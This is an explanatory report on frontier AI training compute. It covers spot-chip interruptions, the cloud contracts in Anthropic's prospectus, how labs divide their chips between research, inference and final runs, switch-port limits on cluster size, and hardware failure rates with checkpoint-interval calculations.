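| 1,000 | 8,000 | 50 | 29 minutes |
| 12,500 | 100,000 | 625 | 2.3 minutes |

After an interruption, the run has to go back to its last *checkpoint*, a saved copy of the model and everything else needed to continue training. With 1,000 servers and removals at random times, the chance of getting through a given hour without an interruption is about 12%. A lab that saved a checkpoint once an hour would need about 3.4 hours on average to complete an hour's work, even if restarting took no time.

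More frequent checkpoints help only up to a point. If the lab saved a checkpoint every five minutes, it would lose an average of two and a half minutes of work per interruption. If each restart then took ten minutes, the run would still lose about 43% of its time. That loss alone could cancel much of the spot discount. The lab would also need to find a replacement server on the same network each time, or continue with fewer servers.

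The 5% figure is only an illustration, and real removals aren't independent. A provider that suddenly needs capacity may take back many servers together. If the 50 daily removals came in groups of ten, the run would stop only every 4.8 hours, but each stop would require replacing ten servers at once.

### Training that tolerates removal

Researchers have tried to make training cope with machines joining and leaving, an approach they call *elastic training*. Most labs and companies still stop the job and restart it with however many machines remain. *LiveR* attributes the restart delay to loading the checkpoint and reconnecting the machines to each other. Faster storage shortens only the loading.

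Loading is slow because checkpoints are large. *Diving into 3D Parallelism with Heterogeneous Spot Instance GPUs* (2025) reports a 180-gigabyte checkpoint for a model with 13 billion weights. That is about 14 bytes per weight, so a checkpoint for a model with a trillion weights would be about 14 terabytes. To save all of it within a two-minute notice period, the servers would have to write almost 120 gigabytes per second, or about 470 with 30 seconds' notice.

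The same study suggests copying as much as possible from the machines still in the job, since the connections between them are typically about ten times as fast as those to storage. This works well when another machine holds a copy of the lost machine's data. It is less reliable when a provider takes back many machines at once, since all the copies of some part of the model may be lost.

Spare machines can shorten the interruption too. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) describes a pool of standby machines that replace any that fail. ByteDance uses past failure rates to work out how many spares will be enough 99% of the time. By the same method, a run on 1,000 spot servers with a 5% daily removal rate would need about 67 spares to get through a day. But the calculation assumes that machines drop out independently, which is reasonable for broken hardware and much less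 so for spot removals. If the spares were also spot machines, the provider might take them back at the same time, so the lab would have to reserve them at a higher price.

Pretraining can even continue as whole sites come and go. *Distributed LLM Pretraining During Renewable Curtailment Windows* (2026) tested this with sites that joined when surplus renewable power was available. Moving the model and restarting the training software took about 115 seconds each time the sites combined their results. But the model had only 561 million weights, and a site could finish its current work and upload the results before it shut down. Spot machines may not have time to do this. Related studies have used models with up to 7 billion weights, for which combining results takes considerably longer, and frontier models are far larger.

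A lab can still use spot chips for work that needs less coordination. *RLBoost*, for example, updates the model's weights on reserved servers and uses spot chips only to generate rollouts.

### Anthropic's cloud contracts

Frontier labs rent most of their chips under long private contracts, so they rarely face this kind of interruption. Anthropic's contracts are the best documented because the company described them in its 2026 prospectus. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic must pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft minimum amounts "regardless of actual usage". *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) gives updated amounts from the version of the prospectus that Anthropic filed on November 2. The table combines the two accounts and includes SpaceX, whose contracts work differently.

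| Supplier | Amount | Period | How Anthropic can get out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Only if Google seriously breaches the contract and doesn't fix it |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Only if Amazon seriously breaches the contract and doesn't fix it |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to mid-2033 | After a serious breach, or for any part of the capacity that Microsoft hasn't delivered |
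| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | May 2026 into 2029 | On 90 days' notice, after initial periods that end in January and March 2027 |

If Anthropic spends less than the minimum with Google or Amazon, it generally has to pay the difference. For example, if it had spent only $100 billion with Amazon by April 2036, it would owe another $10 billion. But many of Anthropic's own customers can reduce their usage or leave with little or no notice, according to *Anthropic is on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026).

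Under these terms, Anthropic pays for the capacity whether or not it uses it, so training a model on chips it has already rented adds little to its bill. But a large run takes those chips away from other uses, such as serving paying customers, and Anthropic gives up a lot if it already has more demand than it can serve. If demand falls short, it can't hand back the idle chips, so a larger training run becomes an attractive way to use them.

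Long contracts give a lab time to plan a run, but a minimum payment in dollars doesn't guarantee a number of chips in one place. Amazon could in principle supply the capacity from one site or ten. We can't tell how large a run the contracts allow without also knowing their terms on location and networks.

### The SpaceX agreements

In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with lower fees in the first two months while SpaceX added capacity. The total is nearly $45 billion (Bloomberg, *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal*, 2026). Either company can end the agreements on 90 days' notice, according to the prospectus passage that Willison quotes.

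The companies have since made the deal much larger. Forlini reports a series of agreements between May and October that could bring Anthropic's total spending to $120.5 billion. Zinner writes that Anthropic expects to have all the capacity by December 2026 and will then pay about $3.1 billion a month. The 90-day clause remains, but neither company can cancel until the initial periods end.

At $3.1 billion a month, Anthropic would pay SpaceX about $37 billion a year. Its minimum spending with Google, Amazon and Microsoft averages about $34 billion a year combined, by Sean's calculation. The comparison is inexact because Anthropic may well spend more than the minimum with those three. Still, a very large part of its capacity comes from a supplier that has its own AI lab and can end the contract on three months' notice.

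According to *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), SpaceX could take back the capacity under the first agreement by early April 2027 and under the second by the end of May. Ninety days' notice is enough time to save a model and move it, so this would be much less disruptive than losing spot chips. But if SpaceX gave notice in the first ten days of a 100-day run like the one in the earlier example, Anthropic couldn't finish the run there. New Carlisle would be safer for a long run, while inference can move to other chips more easily.

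Anthropic also has a financial reason to leave. In the third quarter of 2026, it spent $5.0 billion on short-term compute, about half its bill for compute and infrastructure. The company says this capacity currently costs significantly more than comparable capacity under multi-year contracts. It doesn't name the supplier, but Cape Fear Advisors points out that SpaceX received almost exactly the same amount that quarter from one unnamed customer, which press reports have identified as Anthropic.

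Anthropic plans to replace short-term compute with chips it leases directly. It secures data center space early and commits to chips only once it knows better what it needs. Cape Fear Advisors therefore expects Anthropic to give up the SpaceX capacity first, though it calls this an assumption. This depends largely on whether the replacement chips arrive on time.

### Signed capacity and running capacity

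Labs can wait years between signing a contract and using the chips. Anthropic signed its agreement with Microsoft in November 2025, and the spending period began a year later. Microsoft will deliver the capacity in stages, and some of it could be late. According to Sean, Microsoft told investors in October 2026 that some of the GPU capacity it rents from other companies was behind schedule. Anthropic has also agreed to buy more TPU capacity for delivery between 2028 and 2031, at an estimated cost of $125 billion to $150 billion.

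Anthropic's total commitments are therefore a poor guide to how much compute it can use now. They came to $900.9 billion in the November 10 version of its prospectus, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Only $70.7 billion of this, about 8%, is due in the 12 months after September 2026. About half is due by the end of 2030, and nearly all the rest between 2031 and 2045. The total is about 23 times Anthropic's annual compute and infrastructure bill of about $39 billion, based on the $9.9 billion it spent in the third quarter of 2026.

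Even the total depends on what is counted. In late October, Forlini reported up to $567 billion and Kahn up to $750 billion, both from the first public version of the prospectus. Kahn's figure includes the chips Anthropic leases directly, and that version of the prospectus was missing some totals. The increase to $900.9 billion therefore doesn't mean Anthropic signed hundreds of billions of dollars in new contracts within a few weeks.

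Some of the capacity may never arrive. About $213.8 billion of the commitments on November 2 either depended on conditions, such as a supplier obtaining financing or permits, or came from contracts with termination rights. Anthropic expects to pay nearly all of this after September 2027, according to Cape Fear Advisors. Lambda, a GPU rental company, still needs a lease on a facility, and $34.9 billion of Anthropic's commitment to it will end if it doesn't get one. Nscale, another supplier, has promised only its "best efforts" to raise the money it needs.

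Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in December 2025 that the company has to arrange computing capacity years before it knows how much revenue the capacity will bring in. EconoTimes reports that he also said Anthropic plans around a pessimistic growth scenario, near the 10th percentile, so that it can still pay its bills if demand disappoints. If growth exceeds that scenario, the company will be short of chips and have to look for more at short notice, much as it did with SpaceX.

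OpenAI has a similar gap between planned and running sites. Epoch AI's data from June 2026 covers eight sites in Stargate, OpenAI's data center program. Only Abilene had chips running, about 510,000 H100e. The site in the United Arab Emirates was due to get its first 250,000 H100e by December and to reach 2 million in 2028. An estimate of the largest run OpenAI could have started that June should therefore include the chips at Abilene but not those planned for the Emirates.

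## How a fleet is divided among customers, experiments and the final run

When a lab is ready to start a *final training run*, the run that produces a released model, most of its chips are already serving customers or running experiments. The lab can move some of them to the new run, but how many depends on which work it is willing to interrupt.

### Research and inference

Labs rarely publish how they divide their chips, so most estimates start from spending. Epoch AI used press reports about OpenAI's investor documents to break down the roughly $7 billion the company spent on compute in 2024. Of that, $1.8 billion went to inference and about $5 billion to research and development (R&D).

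Part of the R&D figure is a guess. The documents listed $3 billion for training, plus $1 billion for research compute whose cost OpenAI was spreading over "multiple years" in its accounts. Epoch assumed two years, which would mean OpenAI spent $2 billion on research compute in 2024. If the period was four years, total R&D compute spending would be $7 billion. The documents also date from September 2024, so the last quarter is a projection.

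Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $8 billion on R&D compute in 2025, about half of its total compute spending. Inference spending had more than quadrupled in a year, while R&D spending rose by around 60%. Half of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 was roughly 900,000 H100e, over three times the capacity of Abilene. OpenAI could have filled Abilene with one run and still had about 70% of its research compute for other work. The size of the site therefore limited a single-site run more than customer demand did.

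Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on R&D compute and $2.7 billion on inference in 2025, according to Epoch AI. The inference figure comes from Anthropic's reported gross margin of 40% on $4.5 billion of revenue and the assumption that the other 60% all went on compute. Downing reports an estimate that works out to under $3 billion for inference in the first half of 2026. Anthropic seems to have kept most of its compute for research even while its revenue grew extremely fast.

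| Lab | Period | Compute spending | R&D | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $6.8 billion | 74% | 26% |
| OpenAI | 2025 | $16.3 billion | About 50% | About 50% |
| Anthropic | 2025 | $6.8 billion | 60% | 40% |
| Anthropic | First half of 2026 | $8.9 billion | Most | Under a third |
| MiniMax | January–September 2025 | $180 million | 79% | 21% |
| Z.ai | First half of 2025 | $192 million | 95% | 5% |

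MiniMax and Z.ai are much smaller Chinese labs with few paying customers, which explains their high R&D shares. Epoch's evidence for Google DeepMind is weak, and comes mainly from a line in Alphabet's accounts that covers shared AI research and some unrelated costs. This evidence suggests that DeepMind had on the order of a million H100e for R&D at the end of 2025, out of a fleet of about 1.6 million.

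### The final run's share of research

Epoch AI estimates that final training runs took about $0.5 billion of the $5 billion OpenAI spent on R&D compute in 2024. The $0.5 billion covers all the models OpenAI released or announced between April 2024 and March 2025, but most of it probably went to GPT-4.5. Epoch thinks OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Values in the middle of those ranges (63,000 chips, 122 days and $2.12) give a cost of about $390 million.

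The other $4.5 billion paid for experiments at various scales, synthetic training data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) examines whether other companies divide their research compute similarly. It covers MiniMax and Z.ai because both disclosed their R&D compute spending when they went public in January 2026.

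Denain and Wu estimated the cost of each final run from the number of FLOP used to train the released model. Suppose a model took 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train on Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips. Each H800 has a peak 16-bit speed of 989 trillion operations per second, so at 25% utilization it performs about 8.9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per hour. The run would take 3.4 million chip-hours and cost $6.7 million at $2 per chip-hour. Denain and Wu added up these costs and compared the total with R&D spending from one quarter earlier, since a lab pays for most of the work before it releases the model.

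Final runs made up 22.6% of R&D compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, compared with 9.6% at OpenAI. Pretraining utilization could plausibly be from 15% to 35%, and the price from $1.50 to $3, so the share could be roughly 11–46% at MiniMax and 6–25% at Z.ai.

MiniMax's share also depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, which could have cost between $5 million and $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to 12.2%, with a 90% interval of 6.4–23.5%. That estimate is probably too low, because Denain and Wu could subtract the cost of training Hailuo but not the cost of the research behind it.

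The data support the finding that final runs take a minority of research compute, since even the upper ends of the intervals are below half. Companies behind the frontier might need fewer experiments because they can learn from the leaders' results. MiniMax's higher share fits this idea and Z.ai's doesn't, but the intervals are so wide that all three companies could have the same true share.

A final run's share of spending can also understate its share of the computation. Experiments tend to use chips less efficiently, because jobs fail and chips sit idle between tests. If final runs reached 30% utilization and everything else 15%, the 9.6% of R&D spending that OpenAI put into final runs would correspond to about 18% of the FLOP.

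The final run's share of OpenAI's compute may have fallen in 2025. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that OpenAI made GPT-5's final run smaller than GPT-4.5's, even though its R&D compute budget was rising steeply. New reinforcement learning methods had made it possible to get better results from a smaller model. Epoch gives the example of a model that needs $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of later training. With the new methods, $20 million of pretraining and the same amount of later training could give similar performance.

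OpenAI could have applied these methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch thinks it didn't because the necessary tests would have taken more time and experimental compute than OpenAI had. So even a lab with enough chips for a bigger final run may choose a smaller one because it lacks the compute to prepare for the bigger one.

The experiments are getting larger too. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimated the compute used to develop 36 pretraining improvements in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. The compute needed for those that took significant resources doubled each year. OpenAI's and Anthropic's fleets have been growing faster than that, so each lab should be able to run more of these large experiments over time.

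### A year's compute and the fleet at one moment

OpenAI's final runs took about 7% of its total compute spending in 2024, but they could have used a larger share of its chips while they were running, because a final run lasts only part of the year. If the fleet stays the same size, a run that uses 30% of the chips for three months takes 7.5% of the year's compute (30% × 3/12).

In a growing fleet, a run's share of the year's compute also depends on when it takes place. If a fleet triples at a steady rate between January and December, its average size over the year is 1.82 times its size at the start. A run that takes 30% of the chips in January therefore uses a much smaller share of the year's compute than one that takes 30% in October. The table assumes that each run keeps the same number of chips for three months.

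| Start of the run | Share of the year's compute, for a run that starts with 30% of the fleet | Initial share of the fleet, for a run that uses 7% of the year's compute |
|---|---|---|
| Any time, constant fleet | 7.5% | 28% |
| January, tripling fleet | 4.1% | 51% |
| April, tripling fleet | 5.4% | 39% |
| July, tripling fleet | 7.1% | 29% |
| October, tripling fleet | 9.4% | 22% |

A run's share of the fleet also falls while it is under way, because the fleet grows. The January run that starts with 30% of the chips has 23% by the beginning of April.

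Epoch thinks OpenAI probably trained GPT-4.5 between May and September 2024. If OpenAI's fleet grew fourfold at a steady rate that year, to 384,000 H100 equivalents (H100e), it had about 190,000 in the middle of the year. A run on 63,000 H100s would have used a third of that fleet, yet it cost only about 6% of the year's compute spending. Epoch also estimates the fleet from spending, which gives 506,000 H100e at the end of 2024 and would lower the run's share to a quarter. The uncertainty about the size of the run matters more. It would have used about a fifth of the smaller fleet estimate with 40,000 chips, and about half with 100,000.

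Compute spending has been growing about fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI, according to *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* by Josh You of Epoch AI. Anthropic's spending grew even faster in 2026, from about $3.3 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first quarter to $9.9 billion in the third. A three-month run that cost $1 billion would have been 30% of that spending in the first quarter but only 10% in the third. The fleet probably grew less than spending did, because by the third quarter Anthropic was paying high prices for short-term capacity.

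Outsiders could avoid these conversions if labs published how they were using their chips at a given time. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes compute allocation as one of three things for labs to report. Anthropic published a snapshot for the week of July 13–20, 2026, in which safety work took about 6% of its R&D compute and research done by AI took about 12%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). A similar weekly figure for a lab's largest run would show that run's peak share directly.

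### The cost of a very large run

In 2025, Josh You estimated that a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would need at least 200,000 GPUs, and likely more. OpenAI had about 500,000 at the start of that year, so it would have had to use around half of them for three months. That "would be pretty irresponsible", he told Transformer for its article *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. The article cites an estimate that inference took 44% of OpenAI's compute. If OpenAI had kept serving its customers as before, a run on half the fleet would have left 6% for everything else.

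A simple model gives an idea of how much losing those experiments would slow progress. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a formula by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which the rate of software progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45. Cutting experiments from 56% of the fleet to 6% would slow progress to 37% of its usual rate, so a lab would lose almost two months of progress over a three-month run. A run on 30% of the fleet would leave 26% for experiments, and the lab would lose less than one month. These figures are rough because the formula isn't meant for sudden cuts and ignores anything researchers learn from the large run itself. But they suggest that the loss grows steeply as a run takes up the last of the research compute.

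Taking chips from customers could be even more expensive. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). If it spent less than $3 billion on serving customers, each dollar of inference compute brought in more than $5 of revenue. Forlini's second-quarter ratio of about two to one is lower because it includes research compute. Anthropic would probably lose less than $5 for each dollar of compute it moved, because it could start with the least valuable uses. Still, demand was growing quickly. OpenAI's annualized revenue had passed $40 billion by August, and Anthropic's had reportedly reached $65 billion at the end of July, according to *An update on AI’s most important number* (You and Bye, 2026).

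On the other hand, customers pay mostly for new models. Azhar (2026) calculates in *Anthropic’s S-1 in seven charts* that more than 80% of Anthropic's current revenue comes from models no more than six months old. A lab that delays its next model to keep capacity for inference could soon have less demand for that capacity. Not every new model needs a very large training run, though, as GPT-5 showed.

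Using more chips can also finish a run sooner. Half the fleet can do the same training in six weeks as a quarter of the fleet does in three months, if the software is equally efficient at both sizes. The shorter run interrupts more experiments but for half as long, and the lab can release the model six weeks earlier, which could be valuable when a competitor is ahead.

When a new building opens, a lab can also give it to a final run before it uses the chips for customers or experiments. Experiments are partly preparation for large runs. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, has said that a lab wants to be sure it has the right algorithms before it bets on a large run. The lab eventually has to do the large run, or much of that preparation is wasted.

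A very large training run can produce a disappointing model. Many people found GPT-4.5 disappointing, and You believes OpenAI thought it was worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet. Grok 4, which also used an unusually large amount of training compute, wasn't clearly better than smaller rivals. A lab that gives half its chips to one run has few left to develop an alternative if the result is poor.

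Waiting is attractive because the fleet is growing. The 200,000 GPUs in You's example were 40% of OpenAI's fleet at the start of 2025, by his count, but the same capacity, measured in H100e, was only 11% by the end of the year. His objection is to using an irresponsibly large share of the fleet, which a run of 10²⁷ FLOP no longer requires. Judging by GPT-4.5, a lab will give up a quarter to a third of its chips for a few months. It could use half for a short run or in an emergency, but it would probably have to stop most other research.

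### Models served by cloud partners

Customers can use OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google, which run them in their own data centers. Epoch AI points out that the labs may have no operational control over this capacity and so may be unable to reassign it to research. If a cloud company handed the chips over for a training run, its own customers would lose access.

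For OpenAI, this capacity could have been as much as 435,000 H100e at the end of 2025, more than OpenAI had at any single site. Microsoft paid for these chips and kept 80% of the revenue. Since the two companies renegotiated their agreement in April 2026, OpenAI has received no share of that revenue.

Anthropic, by contrast, pays for the compute behind sales through its partners, counts all the revenue as its own, and then gives the partners a share, so estimates of its fleet include this capacity. It paid its partners about $360 million in 2025, reportedly around half of the gross profit on these sales. If the gross margin was between 40% and 80%, the partners received 20–40% of the revenue, and total sales were between $0.9 billion and $1.8 billion.

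Epoch's estimate of roughly $1 billion implies that partners were using about 10% of Anthropic's total compute to serve its models. At the top of the range, the share would be closer to 16%. Anthropic may have more control over these chips than OpenAI has over Microsoft's because it pays for them, but it can't necessarily take them away from a partner's customers.

Anthropic has more freedom with the inference it runs itself. Forlini describes software that Anthropic spent years building to assign each piece of work to particular chips at a particular cloud company. The software could help Anthropic clear a site for a large run by moving customers' requests to other sites, if those have enough spare capacity. Leaving out the 10% that partners use would lower the estimate of Anthropic's fleet at the end of 2025 from 1.19 million H100e to about 1.07 million, a change well within the estimate's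 margin of error.

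## What joins chips into one cluster, and how many a run can keep busy

A synchronous run can use only the chips that a fast enough network connects, even if the lab clears every other job off the site. That network is fastest inside a rack, slower between racks, and often slower still between buildings.

### Racks, zones and buildings

A rack in Microsoft's Fairwater data centers holds up to 72 Nvidia Blackwell GPUs, according to Microsoft's *Infinite scale*. NVLink connects them at about 900 gigabytes per second, a figure from Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won’t limit AI scaling*. Each GPU also has a network link to other racks that runs at 800 gigabits (100 gigabytes) per second, about a ninth of the NVLink speed.

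Distance also adds delay. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a Meta network that spans several buildings. A message between two racks in the same zone (a large group of racks) takes 7 times as long as one within a rack, while a message between zones takes 15 times as long and one between buildings 30 times. Bandwidth is also lower between zones. If every GPU sent data to other zones at full speed, the network could carry only about 36% of it, an *oversubscription* ratio of 2.8 to 1.

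Meta therefore keeps each copy of the model within one zone or building, so that only the gradient exchange between copies uses the slowest links. In its largest test, 12 copies of a model with several trillion weights ran on about 98,000 H100s in four buildings. When nothing had failed, each GPU performed about 450 trillion operations per second, or 45% of the H100's 16-bit peak. That is high for a run of this size, so the slower links between buildings don't seem to have reduced performance much.

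Microsoft's Fairwater buildings have two stories of racks to bring more GPUs close together and shorten the cables between them.

### Why switch ports limit a cluster

Data passes between racks through switches, and the number of ports on each switch limits how many GPUs the network can connect. *Resilient AI Supercomputer Networking using MRC and SRv6* (Araujo, Chow and colleagues, 2026) calculates this limit for a 51.2-terabit-per-second switch, which has enough capacity for 64 ports at 800 gigabits per second each.

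In a network with two tiers, each lower switch uses half its ports for GPUs and half for links to the upper switches, so it can pass on everything its GPUs send. Each upper switch has one link to every lower switch. There can't be more lower switches than an upper switch has ports, which gives a simple limit:

**most GPUs in two tiers = ports per switch × ports per switch ÷ 2**

A two-tier network of 64-port switches can connect only 2,048 GPUs at full bandwidth. A third tier raises the limit to 65,536, still too few for a cluster of 100,000. The operator would need a fourth tier, less bandwidth in the upper tiers, or several separate networks.

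The alternative is to split each link. The same switch can serve 512 ports at 100 gigabits per second. Each GPU's 800-gigabit link becomes eight 100-gigabit links, each going to a switch in a separate parallel network, called a *plane*. Every plane connects all the GPUs, so each GPU still has 800 gigabits per second in total.

| Speed of each port | Ports per switch | Planes | Most GPUs in two tiers |
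|---|---|---|---|
| 800 Gb/s | 64 | 1 | 2,048 |
| 400 Gb/s | 128 | 2 | 8,192 |
| 200 Gb/s | 256 | 4 | 32,768 |
| 100 Gb/s | 512 | 8 | 131,072 |

OpenAI's *Supercomputer networking to accelerate large scale AI training* (2026) gives the same limit of about 131,000 GPUs for a two-tier network. Messages in a two-tier network pass through at most three switches, compared with five or seven in networks with more tiers. It needs a third fewer optical parts and two fifths fewer switches than a three-tier network of the same capacity.

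OpenAI has built clusters with four planes as well as eight. One of its four-plane clusters ran a training job on 50,000 GPUs, more than the 32,768 in the table. That cluster presumably has less capacity between its tiers, or separate networks for the different GPUs in each server. Either method makes room for more GPUs but leaves some pairs with less capacity between them or a less direct connection.

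The same is probably true of Fairwater, at least at its full size. Microsoft says a single flat, two-tier network can connect "hundreds of thousands" of GPUs there. Fairwater Atlanta's 770,000 H100e would be about 300,000 GB200s, more than twice what two tiers of these switches can connect at full speed. Switches with twice as many ports would raise the limit fourfold, to about 524,000, but Microsoft says its design works with current switches. It hasn't disclosed the network's capacity between tiers. Its claim is plausible as a count of connected GPUs, but doesn't establish that they could all exchange data at 800 gigabits per second.

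Google links each TPU directly to its neighbors in a grid that can contain thousands of chips, and connects the grids with a slower network. Amazon links Trainium2 chips directly in groups of 64 and connects the groups through switches. For both, the question is again how much capacity there is between groups.

A site's total capacity is therefore an upper bound on its largest cluster. OpenAI uses its multi-plane networks at Abilene, where each building holds about 50,000 GPUs. A full two-tier network of 131,072 GB200s would fill between two and three of these buildings and provide about 330,000 H100e, roughly a third of the site's total. Joining all eight buildings would require another tier or lower-bandwidth links between clusters. Meta's test suggests that lower-bandwidth links can be good enough, provided each copy of the model stays in one place.

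The largest training job that Araujo and colleagues describe used 75,000 GPUs. If those were GB200s, like the ones in OpenAI's main clusters, the job used the equivalent of about 190,000 H100s.

### Why larger runs fail more often

Like spot removals, hardware failures interrupt a run at a rate roughly proportional to the number of chips it uses. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 466 interruptions over 54 days of Meta's 16,384-GPU run for Llama 3 405B. Meta had planned 47 of them, for work such as software upgrades. The other 419 were unexpected, an average of one every 3.1 hours.

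More than half of the unexpected interruptions came from faulty GPUs or their memory. Network switches and cables caused 8.4%. Meta's software handled nearly all the interruptions, and only three required significant work by engineers.

This record amounts to one interruption per 51,000 GPU-hours, so a single GPU would stop the run about once every six years. With 131,072 GPUs, eight times as many as that run used, the same rate would produce an interruption every 23 minutes.

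Other clusters have had quite different failure rates. *TrainMover* (2024) cites a Meta figure of 7.9 hours between failures for jobs on 1,024 GPUs. Salpekar and colleagues report 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day for a recurring job on about 32,000 GPUs, and a failure every 18 minutes on 100,000 GPUs. The table assumes eight GPUs per server.

| Meta jobs | Time between interruptions | GPU-hours per interruption | Same rate on 131,072 GPUs |
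|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024-GPU jobs | 7.9 hours | 8,100 | 4 minutes |
| Llama 3 405B, 16,384 GPUs | 3.1 hours | 51,000 | 23 minutes |
| Recurring job, about 32,000 GPUs | 2.6 hours | 83,000 | 38 minutes |
| Estimate for 100,000 GPUs | 18 minutes | 30,000 | 14 minutes |

The job on 32,000 GPUs was more reliable per chip than the Llama 3 run, partly because Meta had learned to find and isolate bad GPUs. But the estimate for 100,000 GPUs implies almost three times as many failures per chip as the 32,000-GPU job had. Very large jobs may have problems that smaller ones don't, or the hardware may have been newer; Epoch AI points out that new hardware usually fails more often for a period. Either way, a prediction for a new cluster could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three.

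### How often to save, and what a failure costs

Frequent checkpoints reduce the work that a run has to repeat after a failure, but saving them takes time. The best interval between them depends on two numbers. Let *c* be the time that training stops for each save, and *F* the average time between failures. If the run saves every *t* seconds, saving takes up a share *c/t* of the time. A failure can come at any point between two saves, so on average it destroys half an interval of work. With one failure every *F* seconds, repeated work takes up *t/(2F)*:

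**share of time lost = c/t + t/(2F)**

A longer interval makes the saving term smaller and the repeated-work term larger. Their product is always *c/(2F)*, whatever the interval, and two positive numbers with a fixed product have the smallest sum when they are equal. Setting them equal gives the best interval and the loss at that interval:

**best interval = √(2cF)**

**smallest share lost = √(2c/F)**

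Young derived the interval formula for mainframe computers in 1974, in *A First Order Approximation to the Optimum Checkpoint Interval*. His example was an IBM machine that failed every 14.7 hours and took 15 seconds to save its work, for which the formula gives an interval of 21 minutes between saves.

The formula counts only the time when training is stopped. *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function* (2024) explains that in large systems, a save can run in the background for several minutes but pause computation for only seconds. For Llama 3, Epoch AI estimates 2.5 seconds per save and roughly 5 minutes to recover after a failure. The next table applies these figures to both cluster sizes.

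| | 16,384 GPUs | 131,072 GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Time between failures | 3.1 hours | 23 minutes |
| Best interval between saves | 3.9 minutes | 1.4 minutes |
| Time lost to saving and repeated work | 2.1% | 6.0% |
| Time lost to 5-minute restarts | 2.7% | 22% |
| Total | 4.8% | 28% |

A cluster eight times as large loses just under three times as much time to saving and repeated work, because it can save more often. But it loses eight times as much to restarts, because it restarts eight times as often and each restart still takes 5 minutes. The Llama 3 column fits Meta's report that more than 90% of the time went to useful training.

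Restarts also get slower as clusters grow. Salpekar and colleagues found that reconnecting 16,000 GPUs took 17 seconds, while reconnecting 98,000 took about 200 seconds. The first step after a restart can take several minutes, compared with about 20 seconds for a normal step. With 98,000 GPUs, the whole restart took up to 10 minutes, even after a lot of work to shorten it. With a failure every 18 minutes, a 10-minute restart left 8 minutes for training, or 44% of the time.

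Epoch AI nevertheless argues that failures won't limit the size of training runs. It calculates that a run training a model the size of Llama 3 would need about 70 million GPUs before failures came as fast as it could save checkpoints to ordinary storage. If the run copies checkpoints to the memory of other GPUs instead, each save takes about a third of a second and the limit rises to 560 million. A million-GPU cluster would also need only about 480 spare servers, or 0.4% of the total, if it took a day to replace each broken one.

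These limits don't include the time it takes to restart training after a failure. At one failure per 50,000 GPU-hours and 10 minutes per restart, a cluster of 300,000 GPUs would have a failure every 10 minutes and get almost nothing done. Epoch's conclusion holds only if most of the GPUs can keep training while a few recover.

### Training on with fewer copies

Meta has built software that, when a GPU breaks, removes only the copy of the model that the GPU belongs to. In a test with 12 copies, the other 11 paused for about three minutes and then continued, while the affected copy restarted with a replacement GPU.

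That copy is hard to bring back in because the others have kept changing their weights. While the healthy copies compute their next step, it downloads the current weights from one of them. At the end of the step, it contributes a gradient of zero, receives the same combined gradient as every other copy, and applies the same update, so all 12 match again.

Salpekar and colleagues calculate that this would raise useful training time from 44% to 80%. In each 18-minute period, the run would spend 8 minutes at full strength, 7 minutes with 11 of the 12 copies, and 3 minutes at a standstill. In the actual test, the run stood still for about 3 minutes after the failure and another 100 seconds when the copy rejoined. The 80% figure seems to rely on two fixes that Meta hadn't yet tested at full size. With the measured times, useful training time would be about 72%.

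When a copy is missing, each step uses less data than planned, which could affect the finished model. Meta tested this on 256 GPUs with much smaller models and found no lasting difference, even when three copies were missing for thousands of steps. It couldn't afford to repeat the comparison at full size. Google's similar system for Gemini continues training on fewer groups of TPUs after a local failure.

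### Network faults and MRC

Llama 3's interruptions came mostly from the chips, but a larger cluster also has many more cables and switches. OpenAI says its training networks have millions of links, and that several links between the two tiers of switches can fail briefly within a minute. A conventional network could take seconds or tens of seconds to find new routes. Pauses that long, several times a minute, would take up much of a synchronous run's time.

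The usual way of sending data between GPUs makes this worse. It sends each transfer along a single path, according to *The Multipath Reliable Connection (MRC) Transport* (2026), so two transfers can end up on the same link while other links have room. If one packet goes missing, the sender has to resend everything from that packet onward.

OpenAI developed MRC with Microsoft and several chip companies to avoid these problems. MRC splits each transfer among hundreds of paths across all the planes. Each packet includes its destination in the receiving GPU's memory, so packets can arrive in any order. If one is lost, the sender resends only that packet and immediately stops using its path. It then tests the path with small packets and resumes using it once enough get through.

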